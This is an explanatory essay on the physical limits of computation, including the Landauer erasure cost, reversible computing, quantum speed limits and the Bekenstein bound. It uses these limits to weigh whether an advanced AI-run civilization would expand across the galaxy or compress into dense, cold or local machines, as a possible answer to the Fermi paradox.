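# Physical limits on computation and whether advanced AI would expand or compress

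## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Physics limits how much computing a machine can do with a given amount of energy, matter, space and time. Some authors infer from these limits that an advanced artificial intelligence (AI), or a civilization run by one, would compute in dense, cold or local machines and leave most of the universe alone. Others infer that it would gather all the matter it could reach. The disagreement is relevant to a puzzle in astronomy, because a civilization that spread across a galaxy should be easy to notice, yet nobody has noticed one.

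In one hypothetical case, an AI runs a civilization around a Sun-like star. It has already built a Dyson swarm, many orbiting structures that collect the star's light, which gives it about 4 × 10^26 watts. It could use more computing than the swarm now provides. It could stay where it is and improve its machines by making the parts smaller, running them cooler and placing them closer together. Or it could launch probes that travel to other stars, mine the planets there, and build more machines, including more probes.

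Sending probes is easier for a civilization of software than it sounds. Human plans for the galaxy usually send robotic explorers first and settlers long afterwards. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) points out that the two missions combine when the settlers are computer programs. The ship that explores a system can carry its future population, and work on the next ships can start while the colony is still being established.

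*Expansion* means taking control of matter and energy over a growing volume of space. *Compression* means computing in a smaller, denser or more local machine instead of taking more space and matter. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026) reviews the signs by which astronomers might recognize alien technology, and contrasts a "compression hypothesis" with an "expansion hypothesis" in much this sense.

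### Four meanings of compression

Compression can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for the rest.

*Kardashev's Classification at 50+* (Ćirković, 2016) describes an extreme case of a compressed machine, called Introdus, which draws on Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. A whole population of uploaded minds shares a virtual world. The hardware that runs it is tiny even by geological standards, and so efficient that its heat can't be distinguished from the natural background. Making parts smaller has already made computing more efficient. According to *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026), the energy per logic operation has fallen by a factor of 10^11.7 since 1950, and miniaturization accounts for about five of those powers of ten.

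A computer may also be dense, with a great deal of matter or energy in each cubic metre. Density is separate from size: a computer as wide as a planet could be made of matter as dense as a collapsed star, while a microchip is small but made of ordinary silicon. John Smart's paper *The transcension hypothesis* (2012) proposes that advanced civilizations move into ever smaller and denser computing and end in something like a black hole.

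Compression can also mean running computers at lower temperatures. In *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* (2006), Ćirković and Bradbury proposed that advanced civilizations would move their computers towards the dim, cold outer parts of the galaxy, where each unit of energy allows more computation. A civilization could instead store its resources until the universe has cooled, a strategy that *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) calls aestivation.

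Finally, a civilization may stay near home. *Against the Empire* (Ćirković, 2008) contrasts an "empire-state", which spreads among the stars and uses the resources of a large volume of space, with a "city-state", which lives mainly off its own planetary system and focuses on using those resources well.

These aims can conflict. A civilization that moves to the galactic rim because it is colder there has to leave home. A cold computer may also have to be very large, because a cold surface radiates little heat per square metre. The efficiency of cold computing therefore doesn't imply that the computer is small or that its owners stay home.

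### Reach and footprint

The idea of staying home is also ambiguous. An agent's *footprint* is the volume in which it computes, and its *reach* is the volume from which it gathers resources. An AI would have a tiny footprint but an enormous reach if it did all its thinking in a body the size of the Moon while robotic freighters brought it hydrogen from a thousand stars.

Even the city-state allows for some of this. Ćirković suggests it could draw on neighbouring planetary systems if necessary, perhaps by bringing resources back instead of colonizing those systems. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) describes another mixture, in which a civilization keeps most of its activity in efficient local surroundings but still sends cheap probes, archives and "seed systems" to nearby stars as insurance. Ćirković also expects city-states to watch the galaxy closely through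 miniature probes, which would give them a distant presence while collecting a great deal of information and hardly any matter.

Arguments about efficient computing bear mainly on footprint. Even if the best possible computer were the size of a city, we would not know how much fuel its owner would bring to it or how many more the owner would build. What an astronomer could see depends a good deal on reach. If a civilization dismantled a thousand stars, for example, those stars would be missing no matter where it did its computing.

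### Bits, heat and the temperature of the sky

A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. Computer memory is made of physical things, such as electric charges or small magnets, that can each be in one of two states and so hold one bit.

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements a system might be in, given what one knows about it. It is also measured in bits. A system that might be in any of W equally likely arrangements has log₂ W bits of entropy, so a memory cell that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 has one bit, and a cell known to hold 0 has none. The second law of thermodynamics says that the total entropy of an isolated system does not fall, apart from tiny chance fluctuations. A machine that lowers the entropy of its memory must therefore raise the entropy of its surroundings by at least as much, usually by releasing heat.

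How much heat this takes depends on temperature. When heat Q flows into surroundings at temperature T (in kelvins, counted from absolute zero), their entropy rises by Q/T. Each joule of heat therefore adds more entropy to colder surroundings, which is why the least heat released by erasing a bit, the Landauer cost, is proportional to temperature.

Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do useful work. For a system with energy E and entropy S at temperature T, it equals E − TS. A civilization can use up free energy but not energy itself, which is conserved. Sunlight reaches the Earth from a surface at nearly 5,800 K and can drive an engine or a computer, but the same amount of energy spread through room-temperature air can do almost no work.

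Every machine therefore needs somewhere cold to put its heat. The cosmic microwave background (CMB), radiation left over from the early universe, fills all of space and now has a temperature of 2.725 K. Gurses describes it as the coldest sink that surrounds every civilization. Some objects, such as large black holes, are colder, but a civilization would have to find or make one. A radiator facing the open sky loses net heat only while it is warmer than the CMB, so it can approach 2.725 K but never quite reach it. A sink this cold is attractive because, by the formula above, a joule of heat released just above 2.725 K carries off about 110 times as much entropy as a joule released at 300 K, roughly room temperature.

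Across most of the galaxy, starlight keeps solid bodies warmer than the CMB alone would. Ćirković and Bradbury put the energy density of starlight near the Sun at 7 × 10^-13 ergs per cubic centimetre, against 4 × 10^-13 for the CMB. Starlight weakens farther out, and beyond nearly all the stars, quadrupling a body's distance from the galactic centre halves its temperature, so each joule can process twice as many bits. The gain continues until the CMB becomes the main source of heat.

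Energy conservation also means that a machine drawing power steadily must get rid of energy at the same rate, apart from whatever it stores in the things it makes. The energy it has to radiate away is its *waste heat*. The swarm in the opening example takes in 4 × 10^26 watts of starlight and, in steady operation, gives off the same amount, mostly as infrared radiation. Better computers would let it perform more operations with that power, but its waste heat would fall only if it also drew less power. Astronomers have looked for such infrared radiation around stars and in other galaxies.

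### The Kardashev and Barrow scales

The Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964, ranks civilizations by the power they use. Type I is roughly the scale of a planet, Type II that of a star and Type III that of a galaxy. In the version Gurses uses, the three types are set at 10^16, 10^26 and 10^36 watts, and humanity, which uses about 1.9 × 10^13 watts, scores 0.73.

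The Barrow scale, proposed by the cosmologist John Barrow, ranks civilizations by the smallest things they can manipulate. It runs from objects the size of their members (Type I-minus) through genes, molecules, atoms, nuclei and elementary particles to the structure of space and time (Type Omega-minus). In the late 1990s, Barrow judged that humanity had only just begun to manipulate atoms (Type IV-minus).

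Vidal and colleagues observe that a civilization may climb Kardashev's and Barrow's scales together, so the two scales don't cleanly separate expansion from compression. Barrow reasoned that manipulating large things takes huge amounts of energy and that manipulating small ones had proved to take less. But Vidal and colleagues note that work at very small scales can also take a lot of energy, as it does in particle accelerators. Ćirković suggests that progress on Barrow's scale might help a civilization advance on Kardashev's, since fine control of atomic nuclei would probably let it run nuclear fusion more efficiently than a star does.

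### The Fermi paradox

The Fermi paradox is that we see no sign of advanced civilizations, despite arguments that they should be common and visible. The paradox is strong because crossing the galaxy takes little time compared with the age of the Earth. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so a probe moving at a tenth of the speed of light would cross it in a million years. Vidal and colleagues calculate that a civilization travelling continuously at that speed could have crossed the galaxy 4,500 times in the 4.5 billion years since the Earth formed. Exploration with stops would be slower, but the estimates they cite for exploring the whole disk are still only 50 million to a billion years. Many civilizations would also have had a head start, because the median Earth-like planet in the galaxy is nearly two billion years older than the Earth.

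Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980 concluded from arguments of this kind that humanity is alone. Vidal and colleagues reject the inference because nobody has searched thoroughly for probes or their traces. Ćirković states a narrower form of the paradox that small hidden probes cannot resolve: a Type III civilization has had ample time to arise in the Milky Way, and there plainly isn't one.

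The absence of a galactic civilization is puzzling only if we have reason to expect one. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) says the Fermi paradox depends on assuming that old societies or "super-AIs" are "exhaustively expansive". The argument for compression is an attempt to explain why they would not be.

### The argument for compression

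Different authors supply different parts of the argument. Put together, it has five premises.

1. *Computing is the main thing that serves an advanced AI's goals.* The historian of science Steven Dick holds that the drive to maintain and improve knowledge and intelligence is the central force in cultural evolution, a claim he calls the Intelligence Principle. Ćirković and Bradbury build on it, and assume that advanced civilizations will try to process information as efficiently as possible. They admit that this is their most controversial assumption. Their defence is that a society devoted to pleasure and a society devoted to achievement would both want all the computing they could get.

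2. *The computing available from a unit of resource rises with density, cold or nearness.* A dense machine fits more operations into a given volume, a cold one releases less heat for each erased bit, and a machine whose parts lie close together spends less time waiting for signals. Ćirković adds that growth beyond some critical size would undermine efficiency through delay, noise and limited bandwidth.

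3. *The gains available at home make more matter unnecessary.* Stars waste most of their potential. Ćirković notes that fusion in a star turns less than 1% of its mass into usable energy, and that the gravitational field of the remnant left when the star dies holds at least ten times as much. A careful civilization could live off its own system for a very long time. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* argues that extra material resources also bring diminishing benefits, so that even a large addition may be worth little.

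4. *Expansion costs more than it adds.* Ćirković and Bradbury assume that interstellar travel will always be slow and expensive for anything larger than nanomachines. Rivals would raise the price further, since a contested frontier has to pay for weapons as well as ships. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) describes a related proposal by Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum, in which the costs of sustaining large-scale expansion leave only compact civilizations that spread very slowly, if they spread at all.

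5. *Nearly all advanced civilizations act accordingly, so the sky looks empty.* *The transcension hypothesis* takes the strongest line, treating the turn inward as a universal course of development and any civilization that resists it as a rare failure. Ćirković's reason for the empty sky is that efficiency is hard to see. City lights make the night side of the Earth conspicuous from space, and the light that escapes upward is light the street lamps have wasted.

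The claims about goals and efficient machines concern footprint, so an AI that accepted both might still build compact computers around every star it could reach. Only the claims that home is enough and that expansion isn't worth it give the AI a reason to limit its reach. The argument also has to use one meaning of compression throughout. If the gain in efficiency comes from cold, for instance, a civilization that stays beside a warm star gives up part of the gain that was supposed to make staying worthwhile.

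Extending a conclusion about one civilization to the whole sky requires further argument. Because probes can copy themselves, a single civilization that chose to expand early enough could fill the galaxy, no matter how many others stayed home. Those that stayed home could also be detectable. A civilization that used all of its star's light would still give off about 4 × 10^26 watts of waste heat.

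## The heat cost of erasing information

The idea that computers are more efficient in the cold comes from a result that Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, published in 1961. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025) traces the question back to John von Neumann, who suggested in 1949 that every logical operation releases at least kT of heat, where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Landauer found that only *irreversible operations*, those whose output doesn't determine their input, must release heat.

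Resetting a memory cell to 0 is such a step, because the cell then holds 0 whatever it held before. Applying an AND gate is another. The gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. If the inputs are random, they carry two bits of entropy and the output carries about 0.81, so a gate that keeps only its output loses about 1.19 bits each time. A NOT gate loses nothing, because it turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0.

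### Deriving the Landauer cost

*Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) derives the least heat that resetting a memory cell can release when the cell is equally likely to hold 0 or 1.

1. Before the reset, the cell has one bit of entropy, which is k ln 2 in joules per kelvin.
2. After the reset it has none, so it has lost k ln 2.
3. By the second law, the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much on average.
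4. Since heat Q raises that entropy by Q/T, Q is at least kT ln 2.

Erasing one bit at 300 K releases at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules of heat, the Landauer limit. At 2.725 K, the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, the limit is 2.6 × 10^-23 joules. The memory cell has the same energy before and after the erasure, so whoever erases it has to supply this heat as work.

The bound depends on the temperature of the place where the heat finally ends up. Gurses points out that refrigerating a computer in warm surroundings doesn't lower the bound. Even a perfect refrigerator has to pass on the k ln 2 of entropy it removes, and putting that much entropy into a room at 300 K takes 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, however cold the chip is.

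The bound also assumes that the bit is unpredictable. Someone who knows that a cell holds 1 can turn it into 0 with a reversible step, which has no minimum heat output. But that knowledge is also stored in a memory, and clearing the memory releases at least as much heat as the reversible step avoided. The same reasoning resolves a puzzle about the second law of thermodynamics. James Clerk Maxwell imagined a demon that watches gas molecules and opens a tiny door to let the fast ones through, so that one side grows hot without any work. The demon has to record what it sees, and erasing the record takes at least as much work as the temperature difference could supply.

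### Laboratory tests

Nobody tested Landauer's argument directly for about fifty years, because the heat from erasing one bit is extremely hard to measure. During that time, some authors inside and outside physics doubted the argument. Experimenters eventually tested it by tracking a tiny object and calculating the heat from its path and the forces on it.

In the first test, in 2012, Bérut and colleagues used a laser to hold a glass bead two micrometres wide in water. The laser jumped rapidly between two spots about a micrometre apart, which gave the bead two resting places, representing 0 and 1, with an energy barrier between them. To erase the bit, the team dimmed the laser to lower the barrier, moved the water so that it dragged the bead towards 0, and raised the barrier again. They repeated each version of the procedure a few hundred times. Slower erasures released less heat, and extrapolating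 to an infinitely slow erasure gave 0.72 kT, close to the predicted 0.693 kT. This figure includes only runs in which the bead reached the correct side, which were at least 95% of runs in the versions used for the fit.

Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, achieved complete erasure and added a control. They steered a 200-nanometre particle with electric fields that a computer updated every 10 milliseconds. Erasure took 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of work in the slow limit. In the control, they lowered and raised the barrier between the particle's two possible positions in the same way but didn't push it to either side, so it still had two possible positions afterwards. This took only 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. Manipulating the particle slowly required almost no work, so the work of erasure came from reducing two possibilities to one.

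Single runs in both experiments sometimes released less heat than the bound, which applies only to the average, because random kicks from water molecules helped move the bead. Other groups have tested the bound in different systems. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) reports heat within two standard deviations of the limit for tiny magnets, which are more like real computer memory than a bead in water is. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) also describes a test with a single atom.

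A useful computer can't erase infinitely slowly, and faster erasure takes more work. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, measured how much more, using a microscopic springy beam that stored a bit by bending one way or the other. For slow erasures, the average work in units of kT was about ln 2 + 4.2/n, where n is the duration in periods of the beam's vibration, each just under a millisecond. An erasure lasting 100 periods thus took about 0.74 kT, and one lasting 10 periods about 1.1 kT. The formula failed below about two periods, when the beam had no time to shed its heat. With control sequences found by machine learning, the work in this range rose more slowly than the formula predicts as erasures got shorter.

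Some experiments appear to beat the limit. In *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath*, Dago and Bellon (2026) erased a bit using 78% of the Landauer minimum energy. They controlled the forces on a similar beam with a feedback circuit, which they set to switch slightly late each time the beam crossed the middle. The delay drew energy out of the beam and cooled it, but it required the circuit to store which side the beam had come from. Dago and Bellon conclude that the circuit acted as a Maxwell's demon, and that the second law still holds when the information in the circuit is included.

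The most recent test used a type of memory that could run much faster. In *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) studied a vortex, a tiny whirl of electric current, in a niobium film at 4.2 K. They pushed it back and forth between two resting places and used its magnetic field to calculate the energy lost. In the best case, when the vortex crossed reliably, each cycle dissipated about four times the Landauer limit. The steady push never reset an unknown bit, so these cycles were not erasures. A simulation of true erasure in the same film gave about five times the limit at 150,000 cycles per second, and the team expects about ten times at 250 million.

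### How far present computers are from the limit

Ordinary chips use far more energy than any of these devices. Gurses takes 0.65 femtojoules (6.5 × 10^-16 joules) as the energy of one switching event in a high-performance logic gate, more than 200,000 times the Landauer cost at 300 K. Published figures range from 0.032 femtojoules for a bare transistor to about 3 femtojoules for a practical circuit with its wiring.

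| Operation | Energy (joules) | Multiple of the Landauer cost at 300 K |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing a bit, heat released at 2.725 K | 2.6 × 10^-23 | 0.009 |
| Erasing a bit, heat released at 300 K | 2.9 × 10^-21 | 1 |
| Ribosome building a protein, per specified bit | 9.3 × 10^-20 | 32 |
| Logic gate expected from 2033 | 3.3 × 10^-16 | 115,000 |
| Logic gate in 2023 | 6.5 × 10^-16 | 226,000 |
| El Capitan supercomputer, per bit of a result | 2.6 × 10^-13 | 90 million |

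The ribosome, which assembles proteins in living cells, shows that molecular machines can work within a factor of 100 of the limit. The comparison is loose because copying information from a template has no minimum heat release per bit. El Capitan's figure is much higher than a single gate's because it covers the whole machine, including memory and communication, and because each bit of a result takes many switching events.

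Cooling matters little for hardware like this. An ordinary gate stores electric charge to represent a 1 and releases it to represent a 0. This loses about CV² of energy, where C is the gate's capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) and V is the voltage. Cooling the gate doesn't by itself change C or V. Running at the temperature of the CMB instead of room temperature gives a 110-fold advantage only to machines that already work close to the Landauer limit. Redesigning today's gates could reduce their energy loss by a factor of 200,000 at room temperature.

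### Computing without erasing

A computer can also avoid most erasures. The Toffoli gate, for instance, has three inputs. It leaves the first two unchanged and flips the third only if both are 1. If the third input starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and applying the gate again restores the original state. Networks of such gates can carry out any computation.

The difficulty is that each gate of this kind uses up a blank bit, and the machine fills with intermediate results. Erasing them would bring back the heat. In 1973 Charles Bennett, another IBM researcher, described a way to clear them without erasing anything:

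1. *Compute.* The machine runs the program in reversible steps and keeps every intermediate result.
2. *Copy.* It copies the answer into blank memory. This step is reversible because the machine knows what the memory held before.
3. *Uncompute.* It runs the program backward, which turns the intermediate results back into blank bits.

The machine ends with its input, the answer and a clean workspace. It takes about twice as many steps as an ordinary computer and needs far more memory while it runs. A program of 10^15 steps that saves one bit at each step would fill 125 terabytes before it could start to uncompute.

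Bennett later showed how to use less of this memory by running the machine for longer. The machine saves its whole state at certain points, uncomputes the steps in between and recomputes them when needed. With one choice of saving points, a program divided into a million stages needs only 55 saved states at once, but the machine runs about 47 million stages. Reilly and Lloyd describe the extra memory as only a constant factor. Some methods achieve this, but their running time can grow exponentially.

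Reversible circuits still lose energy to electrical resistance, but switching them slowly reduces the loss. Charging a gate's capacitance C suddenly from a fixed voltage V turns ½CV² into heat in the wires, and discharging it suddenly produces the same amount again. If the voltage instead rises steadily over a time t, the current is CV/t and the heat produced in a resistance R is (CV/t)² × R × t = CV² × RC/t, so doubling the time halves the loss. Engineers call this gradual charging adiabatic switching. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* describes an experiment that used it to move charge through a resistor without erasing information, and lost much less than kT ln 2.

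Slow switching saves little energy unless the logic is also reversible. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents software for converting ordinary circuit designs into reversible ones, explains that an adiabatic gate that erases information loses CV² rather than just kT ln 2, because the charge has no path back to the power supply. In reversible logic, the energy lost per step falls roughly in proportion to speed, so a chip that runs 100 times slower loses about a hundredth as much per step. Doing the same work in the same time would take 100 such chips, which together would use about a hundredth of the original power. The saving is limited because transistors constantly leak a little current, and slower steps give them longer to leak.

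### Reversible chips in 2025 and 2026

Engineers have begun to build such chips, with modest savings so far. The London company Vaire made a test chip called Ice River that combines reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that oscillates and recovers part of the energy. According to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, the chip drew around 30% less energy in an August 2025 test than a regular chip doing the same computation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for an adder circuit running at 500 megahertz. If that factor is the energy an ordinary circuit would use divided by the energy drawn, the saving is 29%, which is consistent with the Science News figure.

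The chip was a demonstration. Vaire's chief technology officer, Hannah Earley, told eeNews Europe that the company had kept the chip's logic simple and put more effort into the power supply. A second chip is meant to compete on speed, power and area. In April 2026 Peddie, in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*, still described the company's early silicon as a proof of concept.

Superconducting circuits could save more energy. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) describes a design that reuses about 29/30 of its energy from one clock cycle to the next. Gurses cites a measurement of about 10^-20 joules per gate for superconducting adiabatic logic at 4.2 K. On Earth, refrigeration offsets much of that advantage, since even a perfect refrigerator needs 70 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4.2 K to room temperature, and small coolers can need 10,000. Surroundings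 that were already cold would make this refrigeration unnecessary, so space may suit superconducting machines for reasons that have little to do with the Landauer limit.

### Why errors still force erasures

Every physical machine makes errors, and correcting them is irreversible. If each step accidentally flips a bit with probability ε, the bit gains −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) bits of entropy, which is close to ε log₂(1/ε) when ε is small. Error correction restores the bit by moving this entropy into blank bits. The machine must then either erase those bits, releasing at least kT ln 2 of heat for each bit of entropy, or store them and find new blank ones. Reilly and Lloyd conclude that a computation of t steps needs a supply of blank bits that grows as t × ε log(1/ε), which is proportional to the length of the computation however small ε is.

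For example, if the error rate is one in a trillion (ε = 10^-12), each step adds about 4 × 10^-11 bits of entropy, since log₂(10^12) is about 40. A reversible computation of 10^20 steps would then require about four billion erasures. A conventional machine that erased one bit per step would make 10^20 erasures, 25 billion times as many. At 300 K, the minimum heat would be about 10^-11 joules for the reversible machine and 0.3 joules for the conventional one.

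Quantum computers already use reversible logic, but their quantum bits, or qubits, are so prone to error that the machine has to keep measuring and resetting some of them. Google's Willow processor resets 48 qubits every 1.1 microseconds. Gurses calculates from the published error rates that each of these qubits holds only about 0.43 bits of entropy at reset, so in principle a reset could require less energy than kT ln 2. In practice, a reset uses about 6 × 10^-4 joules when the power for the whole apparatus is included.

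Making errors from heat extremely rare takes little energy. To complete N operations without a thermal error, a switch needs an energy barrier of about kT ln N, which is only about 28 kT for a trillion operations, and a well-designed switch can recover that energy. Cooling makes thermal errors rarer still, but near 2.7 K, particles in fast switches tend to escape through the barrier by quantum tunnelling, which cooling doesn't prevent. Radiation and worn-out parts would also cause errors, so an advanced machine might make very few mistakes but could hardly avoid them all.

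### What becomes scarce

The premise that cold yields more computing per unit of resource therefore holds for energy, and mainly for machines near the Landauer limit. Cold improves such a machine's energy efficiency at most 110-fold, and that gain requires a very large radiator. Reversible computing could bring a much larger gain at any temperature, because it reduces the number of erasures as well as the energy each one requires.

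In a machine that reuses nearly all its energy, the limiting resource may be *negentropy*, the amount of disorder that it and its surroundings can still absorb. Reilly and Lloyd show that a system's negentropy limits how many blank bits it can supply. Restoring a used bit takes kT ln 2 of free energy, so a given store of free energy lasts longer with a colder heat sink. Whether a civilization should therefore save its energy for a colder universe is disputed. Entropy can also be discarded in forms other than heat. Gurses mentions a proposal to erase bits into a reservoir of spinning particles, which requires angular momentum instead of energy.

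Hardware may run out before power does. The star in the opening example provides 4 × 10^26 watts, enough for 1.4 × 10^47 erasures per second at 300 K. With one error per trillion steps and negligible friction, that is enough power to correct the errors in about 3.5 × 10^57 reversible steps per second. If each part of the machine took a billion steps per second and contained a million silicon atoms, the parts would weigh about 1.6 × 10^29 kilograms, roughly 60 times as much as all the planets in the solar system combined. A machine made of the same parts with the mass of the Earth would need less than a twenty-thousandth of the star's power to correct its errors.

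Efficient reversible machines would partly support the argument for compression, because a civilization that had them would have little reason to seek more energy. It would still have a reason to seek more matter if it wanted more computing, and the slower it ran its machines to save energy, the more of them it would need. Reversible chips give off less heat, so engineers could pack them more closely, making the machine smaller without reducing the amount of material in it.

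## Quantum and gravitational limits on speed and memory

A reversible computer that made few errors would need little power, but its speed would still be limited. Quantum mechanics restricts how quickly any physical system can change, and quantum mechanics and gravity together restrict how much information a region of space can hold. Both limits depend on the energy a machine contains. This energy can stay in the machine and be reused for the next operation, unlike the energy lost as heat under Landauer's principle.

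### The least time needed to change a state

A bit flips when the device holding it moves from one quantum state to an *orthogonal* one, meaning a state that a measurement can distinguish from the first with certainty. In 1945 Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm showed that a system takes at least πħ/(2ΔE) to reach an orthogonal state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant (1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds) and ΔE is the spread (standard deviation) of the energies a measurement might find. Their result left open whether a machine with very little energy could be extremely fast, because a system's energy can have a low average and an enormous spread.

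Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), proved that it could not. According to the *Margolus–Levitin bound*, a system with average energy E takes at least πħ/2E to reach an orthogonal state, where E counts only the energy above the lowest the system can have. The proof is short:

1. Describe the starting state as a combination of states with definite energies E₀, E₁, E₂ and so on, where pₙ is the probability that a measurement would find the energy Eₙ. Set the lowest energy to zero.
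2. Each part of the combination has a phase, which turns like a clock hand at the rate Eₙ/ħ. The overlap between the starting state and the state at time t is S = Σ pₙ exp(−iEₙt/ħ). It begins at 1 and equals 0 when the two states are orthogonal.
3. The real part of S is Σ pₙ cos(Eₙt/ħ). For every x ≥ 0, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this to each term shows that the real part of S is at least 1 − 2Et/πħ + (2/π) × (the imaginary part of S).
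4. When S is 0, its real and imaginary parts are both 0. This leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ, so t is at least πħ/2E.

A system can reach the bound exactly. If it is in an equal combination of its lowest state and a state with energy 2E, it swings between two orthogonal states, taking πħ/2E each way. A system that runs through a long cycle of different states needs about twice as long for each step. Noise also slows a system slightly. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit*, a 2025 paper, shows that a system with some chance of being in each of its possible states can never reach the bound.

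At ordinary speeds the bound hardly matters. Flipping a bit in a nanosecond requires only 1.7 × 10^-25 joules, about 1/17,000 of the Landauer limit at 300 K. The energy required exceeds that limit only when a flip takes less than about 6 × 10^-14 seconds.

### From a minimum time to a maximum speed

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd used this minimum time to derive a speed limit for computers. He argued that a logic gate that moves its bits to an orthogonal state at every step can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, or 6 × 10^33 for one joule of energy. Margolus and Levitin give half that number because they use the slower rate that applies to long sequences of states.

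Dividing a fixed amount of energy equally among N gates doesn't change the total number of operations per second, because each gate has 1/N of the energy and runs at 1/N of the speed. A joule in a single gate allows 6 × 10^33 successive operations per second, while a joule shared by a million gates allows each of them 6 × 10^27. Cao, Chen and Li (2008), in *Covariant versions of Margolus-Levitin Theorem*, point out that the total stays the same because the average energies of separate parts add up, which their energy spreads generally do not. A few fast gates suit a problem in which each step depends on the last, while many slow gates suit a problem that divides into independent pieces.

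Present computers run far below the quantum speed limit. Reilly and Lloyd estimate that a transistor of the 5-nanometre generation loses about 10^-16 joules per operation. That much energy could flip a bit in less than 2 × 10^-18 seconds, but one cycle of a 5-gigahertz processor lasts about 100 million times as long, mainly because every gate moves millions of electrons to do what one particle could. Simple quantum computers that store bits in the spins of atomic nuclei already flip them as fast as the energy of the interaction allows, although that energy is tiny.

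### Bremermann's earlier limit

Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in 1962. In its usual form, the limit is that a computer of mass M can process at most Mc²/h bits per second, where h is Planck's constant (2πħ) and c is the speed of light. That is about 10^47 bits per second per gram, or 1.4 × 10^50 for one kilogram, a quarter of what Lloyd's formula gives.

Bremermann derived his limit from Claude Shannon's theory of how many bits a noisy channel can carry, using the energy–time uncertainty principle to set the amount of noise. Deffner and Campbell (2017), in *Quantum speed limits*, report that the physicist Jacob Bekenstein soon challenged this step, since the noise energy in Shannon's theory is not the same as quantum uncertainty in energy. Margolus and Levitin avoided the problem by counting changes of state instead of transmitted bits, and their bound follows directly from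 the equations of quantum mechanics.

*Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics* (2009) argues for a much stricter limit, in which gravity caps any processor at about 10^43 bits per second, whatever its mass. This is roughly one bit per Planck time, the timescale at which physicists expect quantum effects on gravity to become important. Such a cap might apply to a single chain of operations, but it is hard to see why it would apply to the combined output of many separate parts. Each part of the machine Lloyd describes would run far below the cap.

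### How much a region can store

The *Bekenstein bound* limits memory to 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits in a sphere of radius R that contains energy E. Bekenstein proposed it so that the second law of thermodynamics would still hold when matter falls into a black hole. The matter takes its entropy with it, so the black hole's entropy has to grow by at least as much. If a small, light object could contain unlimited entropy, dropping it into a black hole would lower total entropy.

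One kilogram has an energy of 9 × 10^16 joules (mc²), so the bound for a kilogram in a one-litre sphere is 1.6 × 10^42 bits. Squeezing the same kilogram into a sphere half as wide would halve this number. According to the bound, a smaller machine with the same energy can therefore hold less information.

*Holographic Limitations and Corrections to Quantum Information Protocols* (2023) states that the bound applies to matter whose own gravity is weak, in otherwise flat space. Physicists long disagreed about how to define the quantities in the bound and whether it was true. Horacio Casini eventually proved a precise version, which concerns how well measurements inside a region can distinguish its contents from empty space. His version doesn't always reduce to a simple product of radius and energy, and it doesn't directly describe storing messages.

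*What exactly does Bekenstein bound?* (Hayden and Wang, 2023) tests whether the Bekenstein bound limits the information someone can receive. In its model, a stationary sender transmits particles to an accelerating receiver, who has access to only part of space and detects noise caused by the acceleration. The bits and qubits that got through stayed within the bound. Zero-bits, a weaker resource that lets a receiver check a quantum state but not reproduce it, exceeded the bound unless the sender was also confined to a limited region and energy. This exception is unlikely to help a computer, which stores bits or qubits and writes and reads them in the same place.

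### One kilogram in one litre

Lloyd applied the limits on speed and memory to an imaginary "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its energy went into computing, it could perform 5.4258 × 10^50 operations per second.

The exact maximum memory depends on physics that nobody fully understands, so Lloyd estimated it by supposing that the whole kilogram had turned into light:

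- Light with that much energy in one litre has a temperature of 5.87 × 10^8 K.
- Its entropy is 2.04 × 10^8 joules per kelvin.
- Dividing by k ln 2 converts this entropy into 2.13 × 10^31 bits.

Including other kinds of particles would change the answer only slightly, since even 10,000 times as many kinds would increase the memory only tenfold. The Bekenstein bound, which only a black hole reaches, is about 75 billion times the estimate. Vidal and colleagues give the one-kilogram machine a memory of 10^17 bits, but this is close to the 3.8 × 10^16 bits Lloyd gives for a kilogram compressed into a black hole, and far below the figure for one litre.

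Dividing the speed by the memory gives about 2.5 × 10^19 operations per bit per second, which Lloyd rounds to 10^19. For a machine that uses all its possible memory, this rate is proportional to temperature. For example, a litre of radiation at 2.725 K contains 4 × 10^-17 joules. It could perform at most 2.5 × 10^17 operations per second on about two million bits, or roughly 10^11 per bit each second.

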